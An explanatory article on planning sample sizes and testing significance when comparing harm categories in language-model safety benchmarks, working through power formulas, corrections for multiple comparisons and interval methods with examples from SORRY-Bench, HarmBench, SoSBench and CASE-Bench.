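# Sample sizes for comparing harm categories in AI safety evaluations: significance, effect size and power

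## What a comparison of harm categories measures, and how its size is planned

A safety benchmark for language models is a collection of test prompts, most of them requests that a careful model should refuse or redirect. Its designers sort the prompts into harm categories such as self-harm, fraud and weapons. An evaluator puts every prompt to a model, and a judge (a person or a second model) marks each answer safe or unsafe. A category's unsafe-response rate is the share of its answers marked unsafe. People compare these rates to see where a model is weakest or whether a new version has improved on the old one.

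Each rate comes from a limited number of prompts, and a different set of prompts about the same harm would have given a somewhat different rate. Power analysis is a statistical method for calculating, before collecting data, how many observations a study needs to distinguish a difference of a given size from that variation.

Take two invented models, A and B, and a benchmark with 100 prompts in each of five categories:

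| Harm category | Model A, unsafe | Model B, unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 5% | 6% |
| Self-harm | 6% | 1% |
| Hate speech | 10% | 9% |
| Fraud | 16% | 8% |
| Privacy | 21% | 15% |

Model A looks weakest on privacy. Model B looks safer on self-harm and fraud, and the two differ little on weapons or hate speech. Which of these gaps would remain with new prompts?

That description assumes that there could be fresh prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and the score as an estimate of the average over that population. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) points out that without an assumption like this, the gap on these exact items is a fixed quantity and there is nothing to test.

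The assumption is a strong one for harm categories. A few people write fraud prompts to a specification, rather than drawing them at random from all possible fraud requests. For *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), a study of 1,250 prompts and the answers to them, trained annotators wrote the prompts to cover four harm categories at four levels of severity, so the results do not show how common those harms are in ordinary traffic. In the invented table, the 16% for fraud and the 6% for self-harm likewise come from two sets of prompts, and one set may be harder than the other. A significance test can make chance in sampling the prompts an unlikely explanation of the gap, but it cannot rule out a difference in difficulty.

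### Four questions, four sample sizes

An evaluator could put four kinds of question to the table, and they do not all need the same number of prompts.

An evaluation can test whether a single category meets a standard. Suppose a developer will release model A only if its self-harm rate is below 10%. The true rate could easily be above that limit despite the observed 6%, because 6 unsafe answers in 100 give a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 12.5% (by Wilson's method, a common one for proportions). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls checking a rate against a fixed limit certification and distinguishes it from detecting a difference between two models. A test suite can be large enough to certify but too small to detect the difference, because comparing two models involves sampling error in two measured rates instead of one.

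Comparing two categories within one model, such as fraud and self-harm, involves two independent samples because each category has its own prompts. If the observed rates are 16% and 6% with 100 prompts each, an ordinary test of two proportions gives a p-value of 0.024. This means that if the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in forty.

An evaluator can use the same prompts to compare two models within one category, or one model with and without a safety instruction. This is a paired design, and it calls for a different test from independent samples. Suppose model A fails on 16 fraud prompts and model B on 8. Treated as independent samples, those counts give a p-value of about 0.08. If 6 of the failures fall on the same prompts, A alone fails on 10 and B alone on 2. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the 12 prompts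 on which the models disagree, and its exact version gives a p-value of 0.039. With only 3 shared failures, the split would be 13 to 5 and the p-value 0.096. Pairing therefore helps more when the two models fail on more of the same prompts. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* uses this exact test to compare models prompt by prompt.

Finally, a developer who wants to know whether one overall safety score hides differences between categories can test all five rates together, without identifying which category differs from the others.

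### Significance level, power and effect size

The standard vocabulary for planning such tests comes largely from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who presents it in *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992). The significance level, α, is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. Cohen describes it as a policy, the largest risk of a false alarm that researchers will accept, and they usually set it at 0.05. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a stated size, called the effect size. Any three of the significance level, power, effect size and sample size determine the fourth.

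The usual target for power is 0.80, which leaves a 20% chance of missing a true difference. With α at 0.05, that is four times the chance of a false alarm. Cohen proposed this ratio as a general convention because much higher power would require more data than most investigators have the resources to collect. The ratio may not suit safety work, since missing a real rise in answers that encourage self-harm may do more damage than raising a false alarm. Prompts are also cheaper than human subjects, and raising power to 0.90 takes about a third more prompts.

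Effect size needs more care, because equal gaps in percentage points are not equally easy to detect. The sampling variance of a rate p measured on n prompts is p(1 − p)/n. It is largest at 50% and shrinks towards either end of the scale. Cohen's solution was to transform each rate first, to φ = 2·arcsin(√p), and to measure the effect as the difference between the transformed rates:

h = 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂)

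The transformation stretches the ends of the scale just enough to cancel the change in variance. Its slope at p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the variance of the transformed rate is roughly the squared slope times p(1 − p)/n, which equals 1/n whatever p is.

The sample size follows in a few steps. Two independent groups of n prompts each give a difference with variance 2/n, and so a standard error of √(2/n). The evaluator declares a difference when the observed h is more than zα standard errors from zero, where zα is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 0.05 (two-sided meaning that a difference in either direction counts). If the true effect is h, the observed values scatter around h, and 80% of them clear that bar when h lies a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Call this second number zβ. Then h = (zα + zβ)·√(2/n), and solving for n gives

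n = 2(zα + zβ)² / h² prompts per group.

With α at 0.05 and power at 0.80, the numerator of the sample-size formula is 15.7. Cohen called effects of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large. He chose these labels by judgement, and they are unrelated to how much harm a difference does.

| Cohen's h | Label | Prompts per group | Detectable rise from a 10% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | small | 393 | to about 17% |
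| 0.5 | medium | 63 | to about 29% |
| 0.8 | large | 25 | to about 44% |

The last column shows that an evaluator who plans for a large effect, with 25 prompts per category, is planning to detect a category that fails more than four times as often as the one it is compared with, and has poor odds of detecting smaller differences. No safety measure could produce a large improvement on a 10% baseline, because even a fall to zero gives an h of only 0.64, below the conventional threshold of 0.8 for a large effect.

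Kotawala quotes Cohen's formula without the factor of 2, which halves the calculated sample size. Cohen's table gives 392 per group for a small effect (393 when rounded up), and the formula produces that number only when the 2 is included.

### The same five points at different baselines

Model A's self-harm rate is 6% and model B's is 1%. For this five-point difference, Cohen's h is 0.295 and the formula gives 181 prompts per group. A five-point difference between 50% and 55% has an h of only 0.10 and requires 1,565 prompts per group. *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design*, an online guide by Sabr Research, also gives 1,565, using a different formula that works with the raw proportions and pools them to estimate the variance.

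The two formulas give different results when rates are near zero. For 1% against 6%, the pooled formula gives about 211 prompts, compared with 181 from the other. Both figures are approximate because they rely on a normal approximation, and 181 prompts at a true rate of 1% yield about two unsafe answers on average. For rare harms, it is safer to treat such numbers as a first guess and check them by simulation. By either formula, the 100 prompts in the invented table give roughly even odds of detecting a gap between 1% and 6% if the samples are independent.

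Rare harms still take large samples to study. A five-point change is enormous when the baseline is 1%, and evaluators of a good model are more likely to care whether a rate has halved. Telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,250 prompts per group. The table in the Sabr Research guide lists accuracy, but it also applies to error rates, since an accuracy of 95% is an error rate of 5%. It gives 1,506 items for detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 3%, and 6,745 for a fall from 5% to 4%.

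The formula also shows what each kind of question costs. Take a true rate of 5% and a comparison value of 10%:

| What the 5% rate is compared with | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| A fixed threshold of 10% | 212 |
| A second category, whose true rate is 10% | 424 in each category |
| A second model on the same prompts, with a true rate of 10% | 281, if the models disagree on 9% of prompts |

The threshold costs half as much per group as the comparison of categories because only one rate has sampling error, so the 2 drops out. For the paired comparison, Sabr Research gives

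n = (zα·√d + zβ·√(d − δ²))² / δ²

where δ is the true gap and d is the share of prompts on which the two models get different verdicts. If the models fail independently of each other, d is 14% and the requirement is 437, about what unpaired samples would need. If every prompt that defeats the better model also defeats the worse one, d is 5%, its lowest possible value, and 155 prompts are enough. How much pairing saves on real data varies a good deal. Kotawala compared paired with unpaired requirements for 40 pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The unpaired formula needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. Those are tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the ratio for refusals may be different.

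### What a benchmark of fixed size can detect

Often the benchmark already exists and nobody can add prompts. The evaluator then turns the formula round and solves for the smallest true difference that the available sample detects with the stated power. This is the minimum detectable effect:

h = (zα + zβ)·√(2/n)

With 100 prompts per category, the smallest effect the comparison can reliably detect is a Cohen's h of 0.40. This is the difference between a true rate of 10% in one category and about 25% in the other.

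This differs from the smallest gap that would count as significant. An observed difference is significant at the 0.05 level once h reaches 0.28, for example 10% against roughly 20%. But if the true rates were 10% and 20%, about half of all repetitions of the study would not find a significant difference. Kotawala gives an example from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B were 0.46 points apart, with a p-value of 0.049 by one version of McNemar's test and 0.054 by another. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

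The benchmark for the minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would change a decision. It is fixed before anyone sees the data. If a developer would delay a release over a rise from 10% to 15%, but the sample is too small to detect anything less than a rise to 25%, then a result of "no significant difference" does not justify going ahead with the release.

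### All categories at once, and many pairs

To test whether any of several categories differ, evaluators use the chi-square test. It compares the number of unsafe answers in each category with the number that would be there if all categories shared one rate, and adds up the squared discrepancies, each divided by its expected count. The matching effect size is Cohen's w. In general it is the square root of the sum, over all cells of the table, of (P₁ − P₀)²/P₀, where P₀ is the proportion of observations expected in a cell if there is no difference and P₁ the proportion expected under the assumed difference. With equal numbers of prompts per category and two possible verdicts, it reduces to something easier to picture:

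w = (standard deviation of the category rates) / √(p̄(1 − p̄))

where p̄ is the overall unsafe-response rate. The conventional values are 0.1 for small, 0.3 for medium and 0.5 for large. At an overall rate of 10% they correspond to category rates that scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 3, 9 and 15 points.

Cohen's table gives the total sample by degrees of freedom, which here are the number of categories minus one. Comparing five categories takes 1,194 prompts in total to detect a small effect, 133 for a medium one and 48 for a large one. With seven categories, the totals are 1,362, 151 and 54 respectively. The total rises slowly as categories are added, so the number per category falls, from 239 with five categories to 195 with seven for a small effect. The total of 48 has little practical use for safety data because it leaves only about ten prompts per category. At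 a 10% failure rate, about one unsafe answer is expected in each category, which is too few for the chi-square approximation to be reliable.

For model A in the invented table, the test gives a chi-square of 18.1 on 4 degrees of freedom, a p-value of 0.001 and a w of 0.19. The five rates are almost certainly not all equal. To find out which ones differ, the evaluator has to compare them in pairs.

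Five categories make ten pairs. At α = 0.05 each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of at least one. Pairs that share a category are not independent, which lowers the figure somewhat, but it stays far above 5%. The family of tests is the set of comparisons over which an evaluator wants to limit this risk. The simplest way to limit it is the Bonferroni rule, which divides α by the number of tests in the family. The chance of any false alarm is then at most α, however the tests depend on one another. Some less strict corrections give the same guarantee.

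For ten pairs, the rule sets the significance threshold at 0.005. Five of model A's ten pairs are significant at 0.05 when considered individually, but only two, privacy against weapons and privacy against self-harm, are significant at 0.005. Fraud against self-harm, with a p-value of 0.024, is no longer significant.

The correction should also be applied when planning the sample size. At α = 0.005, zα rises from 1.96 to 2.81, and the requirement for a small effect rises from 393 prompts per group to 666. For 1% against 6%, it rises from 181 to 307. A tenfold stricter test therefore needs only about 70% more data. An evaluator who only wants to compare models A and B within each category has five tests, so α is 0.01 and a small effect requires 584 prompts per group with unpaired samples. This α matches Cohen's recommendation of 0.01 per test for studies with several hypotheses. Deciding in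 advance which comparisons matter can thus reduce the number of prompts needed.

### Power analysis reaches language-model evaluation

Cohen's first survey of power, published in 1962, found that studies in one psychology journal had, on average, a 48% chance of detecting a medium effect. Thirty years later he was still complaining that hardly anyone had changed their habits. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) is the equivalent survey for research on language processing. It examined GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests on which researchers were then competing for small improvements. The smallest of the GLUE test sets, WNLI, has 147 items. Its minimum detectable effect against the best model of the day was 5.3 percentage points, but papers that claimed an improvement on it reported an average gain of 1.7 points. Card and colleagues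 predicted that 46% of all the published comparisons they collected had adequate power.

Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation. The researcher assumes a true difference, generates thousands of artificial data sets of the planned size, and runs the planned test on each. The power is the share of tests that come out significant in the assumed direction. This works for designs with no convenient formula, and it requires the researcher to write down the assumptions. The assumed difference is hard to choose. They suggest basing it on results from a separate validation set, on the size of past improvements on the same task or, if neither is available, on moderate default values, and calculating power for a range of differences rather than just one. They also warn that a significant result from a small study tends to exaggerate the true difference, because only an exaggerated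 difference could have reached significance. A harm category that stands out on 25 prompts will therefore usually look less alarming on another 25.

Miller, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, adapted the sample-size formula to the way people test language models, where two models usually answer the same questions and either may answer a question differently on a second try:

n = (zα + zβ)²·(ω² + σ²A/K_A + σ²B/K_B) / δ²

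Here δ is the smallest gap in average score worth detecting. ω² is the variance, from question to question, of the difference between the two models' expected scores, and it shrinks when the same questions are hard for both models. The σ² terms measure the randomness in each model's answers to a given question, and K is the number of times the evaluator samples an answer to each question. In Miller's worked example, the answers have no randomness and ω² is 1/9, which corresponds to scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of one third between the models. Detecting a gap of 3 points then takes 969 questions. (Miller gives the correlation as 0.5, but that would make ω² 1/12 and the requirement 727.) Miller concludes that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions in total. On those assumptions, a designer who wants to detect the same gap within every harm category would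 need that many in each category.

In a second example, with 198 questions, the minimum detectable effect is about 13 points with one answer per question and about 7.5 points with ten. Further repeats would gain little, because even unlimited sampling would not reduce ω², which keeps the minimum detectable effect at 6.6 points or more. Detecting smaller effects requires new questions.

Miller's published formula assumes paired samples, although Kotawala describes it as one for unpaired samples. For safe-or-unsafe verdicts with one answer per prompt, its bracketed term equals d − δ², so the result is close to that of the McNemar calculation above. For rates of 10% and 5%, Miller's formula gives 275 prompts and McNemar gives 281.

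In 2026 several software packages made these calculations available to people who would not do them by hand. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) introduced sk-power, a Python library for simulating an evaluation before running it and estimating its minimum detectable effect. Kotawala's llm-power does the paired calculations. The library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) takes a table with one row per model and item and an optional column for the category. It runs every pairwise comparison of models, within each category if the user wants, and corrects for all of them, including those the user does not plan to report.

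Chandrahas applied this method to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Those gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and each would have been significant at 0.05 in a two-proportion test without the correction. Only overall scores were public, so the analysis had to treat the samples as unpaired, and paired data might have made some of the three gaps significant. Still, MMLU has more than a hundred times as many questions as a harm category in the invented table.

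Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that most existing statistical advice assumes large benchmarks, and cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. Arawjo's package, evalstats, selects its methods based on simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items, a range that includes many harm categories. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

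## SORRY-Bench: ten prompts in each of 44 categories

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 440 prompts, ten in each of 44 harm categories that range from self-harm and fraud to legal advice and religious promotion. Ten prompts per category are too few for Arawjo's package to report any statistics. Xie and colleagues tested 56 language models and published the share of requests that each model fulfilled in each category. This is the same measure as the unsafe-response rate, although many people would not call every fulfilled request for legal advice harmful.

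### Why every category has the same number

SORRY-Bench uses equal quotas because earlier datasets covered some categories far more than others. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort 3,656 prompts from ten of these datasets into the 44 categories. Fraud, sexually explicit content and social stereotypes each had about three times as many prompts as self-harm. The researchers argue that failures in the categories with fewer prompts can be just as serious.

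This kind of imbalance also distorts the total score. If a model fails on 50% of self-harm prompts and 5% of fraud prompts, its combined failure rate is 27.5% when the test has equal numbers of each, but 16% when it has three fraud prompts for every self-harm prompt.

Equal sample sizes also make pairwise comparisons between categories most precise for a fixed total number of prompts. The variance of the difference depends on 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, which is smallest when the two samples are the same size. Splitting 20 prompts 15 to 5 instead of 10 to 10 raises this sum by a third.

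Nine members of the research group collected the prompts. Each took about five categories and filled a quota of ten prompts per category by reusing suitable prompts from the earlier datasets or writing new ones. Only 26 of the 440 prompts match an earlier prompt word for word. The description of this process includes no statistical reason for the quota. Because one person assembled each category, a gap between two categories may partly reflect two collectors' different ideas of a hard request.

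For their error analysis, Xie and colleagues ran 26 of the models three times on the same prompts and found that the rates changed little. These repeats do not measure how much the rate would change with ten other prompts about the same harm.

### What ten prompts can show

With samples this small, the usual way to compare two categories is Fisher's exact test, which counts possible outcomes instead of relying on a normal approximation. Suppose a model gives 0 unsafe answers out of 10 in one category and 5 out of 10 in another. If the category made no difference, the five unsafe answers would be equally likely to fall on any five of the 20 prompts. Of the 15,504 ways to choose five prompts from 20, 252 (1.6%) put all five in the second category. Adding the equally extreme result, with all five in the first category, gives a p-value of 0.033. For 0 against 4, the same calculation gives 0.087,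 which is not significant.

| Unsafe answers in the safer category | Fewest unsafe answers in the other category for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With ten prompts per category, the power formula from the previous section gives a minimum detectable effect of h = 1.25. If one category has a true rate of 10%, the other would need a true rate of 66%. This is optimistic because the formula uses the normal approximation. An exact calculation over every possible pair of counts shows that Fisher's test would detect that difference only 59% of the time. For 80% power, the higher rate has to be about 78%.

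Fisher's test loses power because ten prompts per category allow so few outcomes. In the example above, the p-value jumps from 0.087 to 0.033. The test is therefore much stricter than its nominal 5% level. It gives a false positive about 1.3% of the time if both categories have a true rate of 50%, and about 0.1% of the time if both have a true rate of 10%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found the same conservatism in simulations and recommends a Bayesian comparison for small samples. The comparison initially treats every true failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, then updates on the data. For 0 failures of 10 in one category and 4 of 10 in another, it gives a 98% probability that the second category has the higher rate. That gap of four is enough for a 95% interval for the difference to exclude zero. The gain is small, and it depends on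 the starting assumption that a 90% failure rate is as plausible as a 10% one.

Comparing two models within a category is no easier, even though both answer the same ten prompts. If one model refuses all ten, the other must fail to refuse at least six for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level in an exact McNemar's test. Six failures give p = 0.031, and five give p = 0.063.

The 44 categories form 946 pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.00005. Only the most extreme result possible, 0 of 10 against 10 of 10, falls below it (p = 0.00001). A result of 0 of 10 against 9 of 10 has p = 0.00012. Testing all the pairs with 80% power to detect 10% against 25% would require about 290 prompts per category, or nearly 13,000 in total.

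Across the 56 models, harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes had the lowest average rates of unsafe answers, between 9% and 11%. Legal advice, religious promotion and the promotion of ethical beliefs had the highest, between 74% and 80%. Each average summarises 560 answers, but averaging over models reduces uncertainty less than that number suggests, because every model answered the same ten requests. The gap between the two sets of categories is still hard to attribute to the choice of prompts. Even for a single model, 1 unsafe answer in 10 against 8 in 10 gives a p-value of 0.005. However, ten different requests could easily reverse the order within each set of three.

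A single compliance rate of zero can also be misleading. In 41 of the 44 categories, at least one model refused all ten requests. A model with a true compliance rate of 20% would refuse all ten about 11% of the time, and with 56 models there are many chances for this to happen.

### Intervals for a rate based on ten answers

A confidence interval shows how imprecisely ten answers estimate a single rate. The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations is approximately normal. Ten yes-or-no answers have only eleven possible averages, and when the true rate is near zero their distribution is lopsided, so the normal approximation is poor.

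The formula's second weakness is that it estimates the sampling error from the observed rate. When a model gives no unsafe answers, the estimated error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, even though ten refusals don't prove that the model always refuses.

Wilson's method avoids this by working from the other direction. It keeps every true rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. Solving for p gives

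(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval does not use the normal approximation. It contains every true rate at which the probabilities of a count at least as high as the observed one and of a count at least as low are both 2.5% or more. For 0 of 10, the upper limit is the rate p at which ten refusals in a row have a 2.5% probability. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 31%.

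| Unsafe answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% | 19% to 81% |

A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated studies. With ten prompts and a true rate of 10%, the normal interval contains it only 65% of the time, mostly because the interval excludes the true rate whenever the model refuses all ten prompts. Wilson's interval contains it 93% of the time, and the exact interval 99%. The exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage, so its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

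Bowyer and colleagues checked this more generally. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 items, the normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by resampling the observed data, also fell short of 95%. Wilson's method and a simple Bayesian interval performed well at every size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. They add that the problem also affects large benchmarks divided into small subtasks, because each subtask needs its own interval.

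### Five questions in each of 14 categories

Some benchmarks have even smaller categories. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 categories. With one safe-or-unsafe verdict per question for a single model, even the largest possible difference between two categories, 0 of 5 against 5 of 5, has a p-value of 0.008. That is far too high to remain significant after correction for all 91 pairs of categories.

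Wang and colleagues compared categories across models rather than within one model. For each question, they averaged the rate of harmful answers over all the models and test conditions in their study, which included 59 small models. This gave five averages per category, and they calculated a confidence interval from the spread of those five. This approach is sound because it treats the questions as the sample, rather than counting thousands of answers as if they were independent. The intervals were 26.5 percentage points wide on average. Category means ranged from 17.5% (8.6% to 26.4%) for health consultation to 60.9% (51.3% to 70.5%) for government decisions.

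They conclude that the order of the middle categories is uncertain but the extreme groups differ, citing pairwise Welch tests (t-tests that allow unequal variances) with p-values below 0.05. They do not mention correcting for the number of pairs. They also chose the groups after seeing the results, and the highest and lowest of 14 averages will differ even if all the true rates are equal.

The published intervals are enough to test the claim. They imply a standard error of about 5 points for a typical category. If all 14 categories had the same true average, the highest and lowest observed averages would still differ by about 17 points by chance. Tukey's range test, which accounts for picking out the highest and lowest categories, requires a gap of about 25 points for significance. The observed gap is 43 points, so the two categories do differ. A Welch test of the two gives a p-value of about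 0.00002, well under the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0005 for 91 pairs.

The claim about groups is weaker. Wang and colleagues put six categories in the high group and three (health consultation, hate speech and legal opinion) in the low group, giving 18 pairs between the groups. Before correction for multiple comparisons, 15 of these pairs are significant at 0.05 when recalculated from the intervals. Fraud does not differ significantly from hate speech or legal opinion, nor does harm to children from legal opinion. After correction for 91 pairs, only five remain significant, and all five involve health consultation. The data therefore support the claim that health consultation is unusually low more than the claim that there is a low group.

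### Larger categories: HarmBench and SoSBench

*HarmBench* (2024) drew its seven categories from AI companies' usage policies and the research literature, and did not make them equal in size. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes for the 398 prompts it analysed: 100 on copyright, 67 on cybercrime, 65 on misinformation, 63 on illegal activities, 56 on chemical and biological harm, 25 on harassment and 22 on general harm. Comparing copyright with harassment uses 125 prompts but is only as precise as comparing two categories of 40 prompts each.

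Broad categories also obscure how models handle specific harms. *HarmBench* places encouragement of self-harm under harassment and assistance with suicide under illegal activities, so a developer cannot determine from either category's rate how a model handles self-harm.

*SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with 500 prompts in each of six scientific domains. The table below compares the benchmarks using the formula for two independent samples, with no correction for multiple tests. The figures for five and ten prompts are rough, for the reasons above.

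| Benchmark | Prompts per category | Rate detectable against 10%, with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, for one model | 5 | 87% |
| SORRY-Bench | 10 | 66% |
| HarmBench, two smallest categories | 22 and 25 | 45% |
| HarmBench, two largest categories | 67 and 100 | 27% |
| SoSBench | 500 | 16% |

Jiang and colleagues give confidence intervals only for each model's overall rate, but their domain rates are precise enough to compare. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 had rates of 10.4% in physics, 10.8% in biology, 12.2% in chemistry, 14.2% in psychology, 33.2% in medicine and 41.8% in pharmacology. In two-proportion tests, medicine and pharmacology each differ from the other four domains with p-values far below 0.0033, the threshold after correcting for 15 comparisons. The difference between medicine and pharmacology narrowly misses that threshold, with a p-value of 0.005. The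 other four domains don't differ significantly from one another, even without the correction. With ten prompts per domain, hardly any of these differences would have been detectable.

Those 500 prompts probably give less information than 500 independent prompts would. Jiang and colleagues had a language model create them by varying earlier prompts built around regulated substances and other hazardous terms. Prompts that share a term or template are likely to succeed or fail together.

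They also offer a reduced set with 50 prompts per domain, and report that its results correlate at 0.997 with those of the full set. A correlation this high is easier to reach when the models differ widely, and the overall rates of the general-purpose models here run from 11% to 88%. The high correlation does not guarantee accurate rates for single domains. OpenAI's o4-mini had a rate of 46% in medicine on the full set, but 20% and 36% in two baseline runs on the reduced set. Sampling 50 prompts would usually give a rate between 32% and 60%, so the 20% probably also reflects some other difference between the runs.

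### The case for small balanced sets

Ten prompts per category are a poor basis for ranking categories, but they allow broad coverage and are a reasonable screen for common failures. A designer with 440 prompts could have 44 categories of ten or four of 110, and only the finer division can show that most models readily give legal advice while refusing nearly all requests about harassment. As a screen, ten prompts have an 89% chance of producing at least one unsafe answer if a model's true rate in the category is 20%. At a true rate of 5%, the chance drops to 40%, so the screen would miss most failures that rare. A category that looks bad can then be retested with a larger set of new prompts.

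The other practical argument against more prompts is the time and money they would take, though this applies more to human work than to computing. Xie and colleagues estimate that judging one model's 440 answers with GPT-4o could cost $3 and take 20 minutes. With 500 prompts per category, that would be $150 and about 17 hours per model. A small judge model they trained takes about ten seconds for 440 answers, so it could judge the larger set in less than ten minutes. Six of the researchers spent about 50 hours labelling 7,040 answers to train and check the judges, and the same procedure with 100 prompts per category would have taken about 500 hours. The finished prompts can be reused, and CASE-Bench took its queries from SORRY-Bench.

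The totals are also usable. GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of the 440 requests, with a Wilson interval from 26% to 34%. An evaluator has 80% power to distinguish two models with true overall rates of 30% and 39%, even if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same prompts. At an overall rate of 30%, a single test of whether all 44 categories share one rate has reasonable power to detect a standard deviation of about 12 points among the true category rates.

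The standard chi-square approximation may be unreliable with so few prompts per category, but a permutation test doesn't depend on it. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* uses one for tables with sparse or empty cells, shuffling the labels 50,000 times and comparing the real chi-square value with the shuffled ones. The paper also calls category comparisons with small denominators exploratory, a description that would fit nearly every pairwise comparison in SORRY-Bench.

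A precise total can still be hard to interpret. Stewart and colleagues tested whether one underlying tendency to refuse could explain 81 models' results on HarmBench. A statistical model with a separate ability for each of the seven harm categories predicted withheld verdicts better than the best model with a single ability. The HarmBench total therefore combines several tendencies, and copyright makes up a quarter of it because a quarter of the prompts are about copyright. SORRY-Bench's equal quotas remove the effect of unequal category sizes, but they impose another weighting, in which religious promotion counts as much as self-harm.

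## CASE-Bench: assuming a large effect when no earlier study has the same design

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) measures whether people judge the same request differently once they know who is asking and why, and whether language models agree with them. It pairs each of 450 queries from an earlier version of SORRY-Bench with two contexts, one meant to make an answer safe and the other unsafe. In an invented example, a company's security trainer asks for a convincing phishing email in one context, and a stranger with a list of pensioners' addresses asks for it in the other. The contexts follow a template from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which whether a flow of information is proper depends on who sends it, who receives it and on what terms.

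That makes 900 items. About 21 crowd workers judged each item, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, and their majority verdict serves as the correct answer. Seven language models then judged the same items, and their agreement with the majority ranged from 78% for GPT-4o to 89% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The sample here therefore consists of people as well as prompts. Earlier studies mostly settled each label by a vote among a few annotators, while Sun and colleagues recruited more and used a power analysis to decide how many. Adding raters makes each label more reliable. If 60% of all potential raters would call an answer safe, the majority of a three-person panel will call it safe 65% of the time, and the majority of a 21-person panel will do so 83% of the time. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* found that even five to ten responses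 per item are too few for many common metrics, so 21 is high by the field's standards.

A power analysis also needs an effect size. In this design, the effect size is how much a change of context shifts the share of raters who call an answer safe. Earlier safety benchmarks had often left context out, so no study was an obvious source for that number.

### What 21 raters can detect

The *CASE-Bench* abstract describes the number of annotators as sufficient "to ensure the detection of statistically significant differences" between the conditions. No sample size can ensure that, and the abstract does not state the assumed effect size, the significance level or the power.

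The number of raters still shows what kind of effect the design suits. Suppose that separate groups of 21 people judge a query in its two contexts, with a two-sided α of 0.05 and power of 0.80. The minimum detectable effect is then

h = (1.96 + 0.84)·√(2/21) = 0.86

which is slightly above Cohen's threshold for a large effect. If 30% of people would call an answer safe in the unsafe context, about 72% would have to call it safe in the other one. Twenty-one per group is also exactly what a one-sided t-test requires at 80% power for a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, the conventional large effect for averages. That match may be a coincidence, and Sun and colleagues may have reached the number by another route.

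All of this concerns a single query, whereas the main result of *CASE-Bench*, that context influences human judgments (p < 0.0001 in a z-test), concerns the whole benchmark. With 450 queries and 21 raters, there are 9,450 judgments per context. If they were independent, a true difference of two percentage points around 50% would be detectable, and an observed difference of three points would be enough for p < 0.0001. They are not independent, because each query receives 21 judgments. An analysis that counts only the 450 majority verdicts per context would need a difference of about 13 points to reach the same p-value. Sun and colleagues call the influence substantial as well as significant. They may well be right, but the p-value alone cannot show that the influence is substantial.

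When 21 raters judge a single query, at least 16 have to agree before an exact test can distinguish their verdict from an even split. If 12 say "safe" and nine say "unsafe", the query is labelled "safe", although the 95% interval for the true share saying "safe" runs from 37% to 76%. A model that answers "unsafe" is marked wrong, even though nine of the 21 raters gave the same answer.

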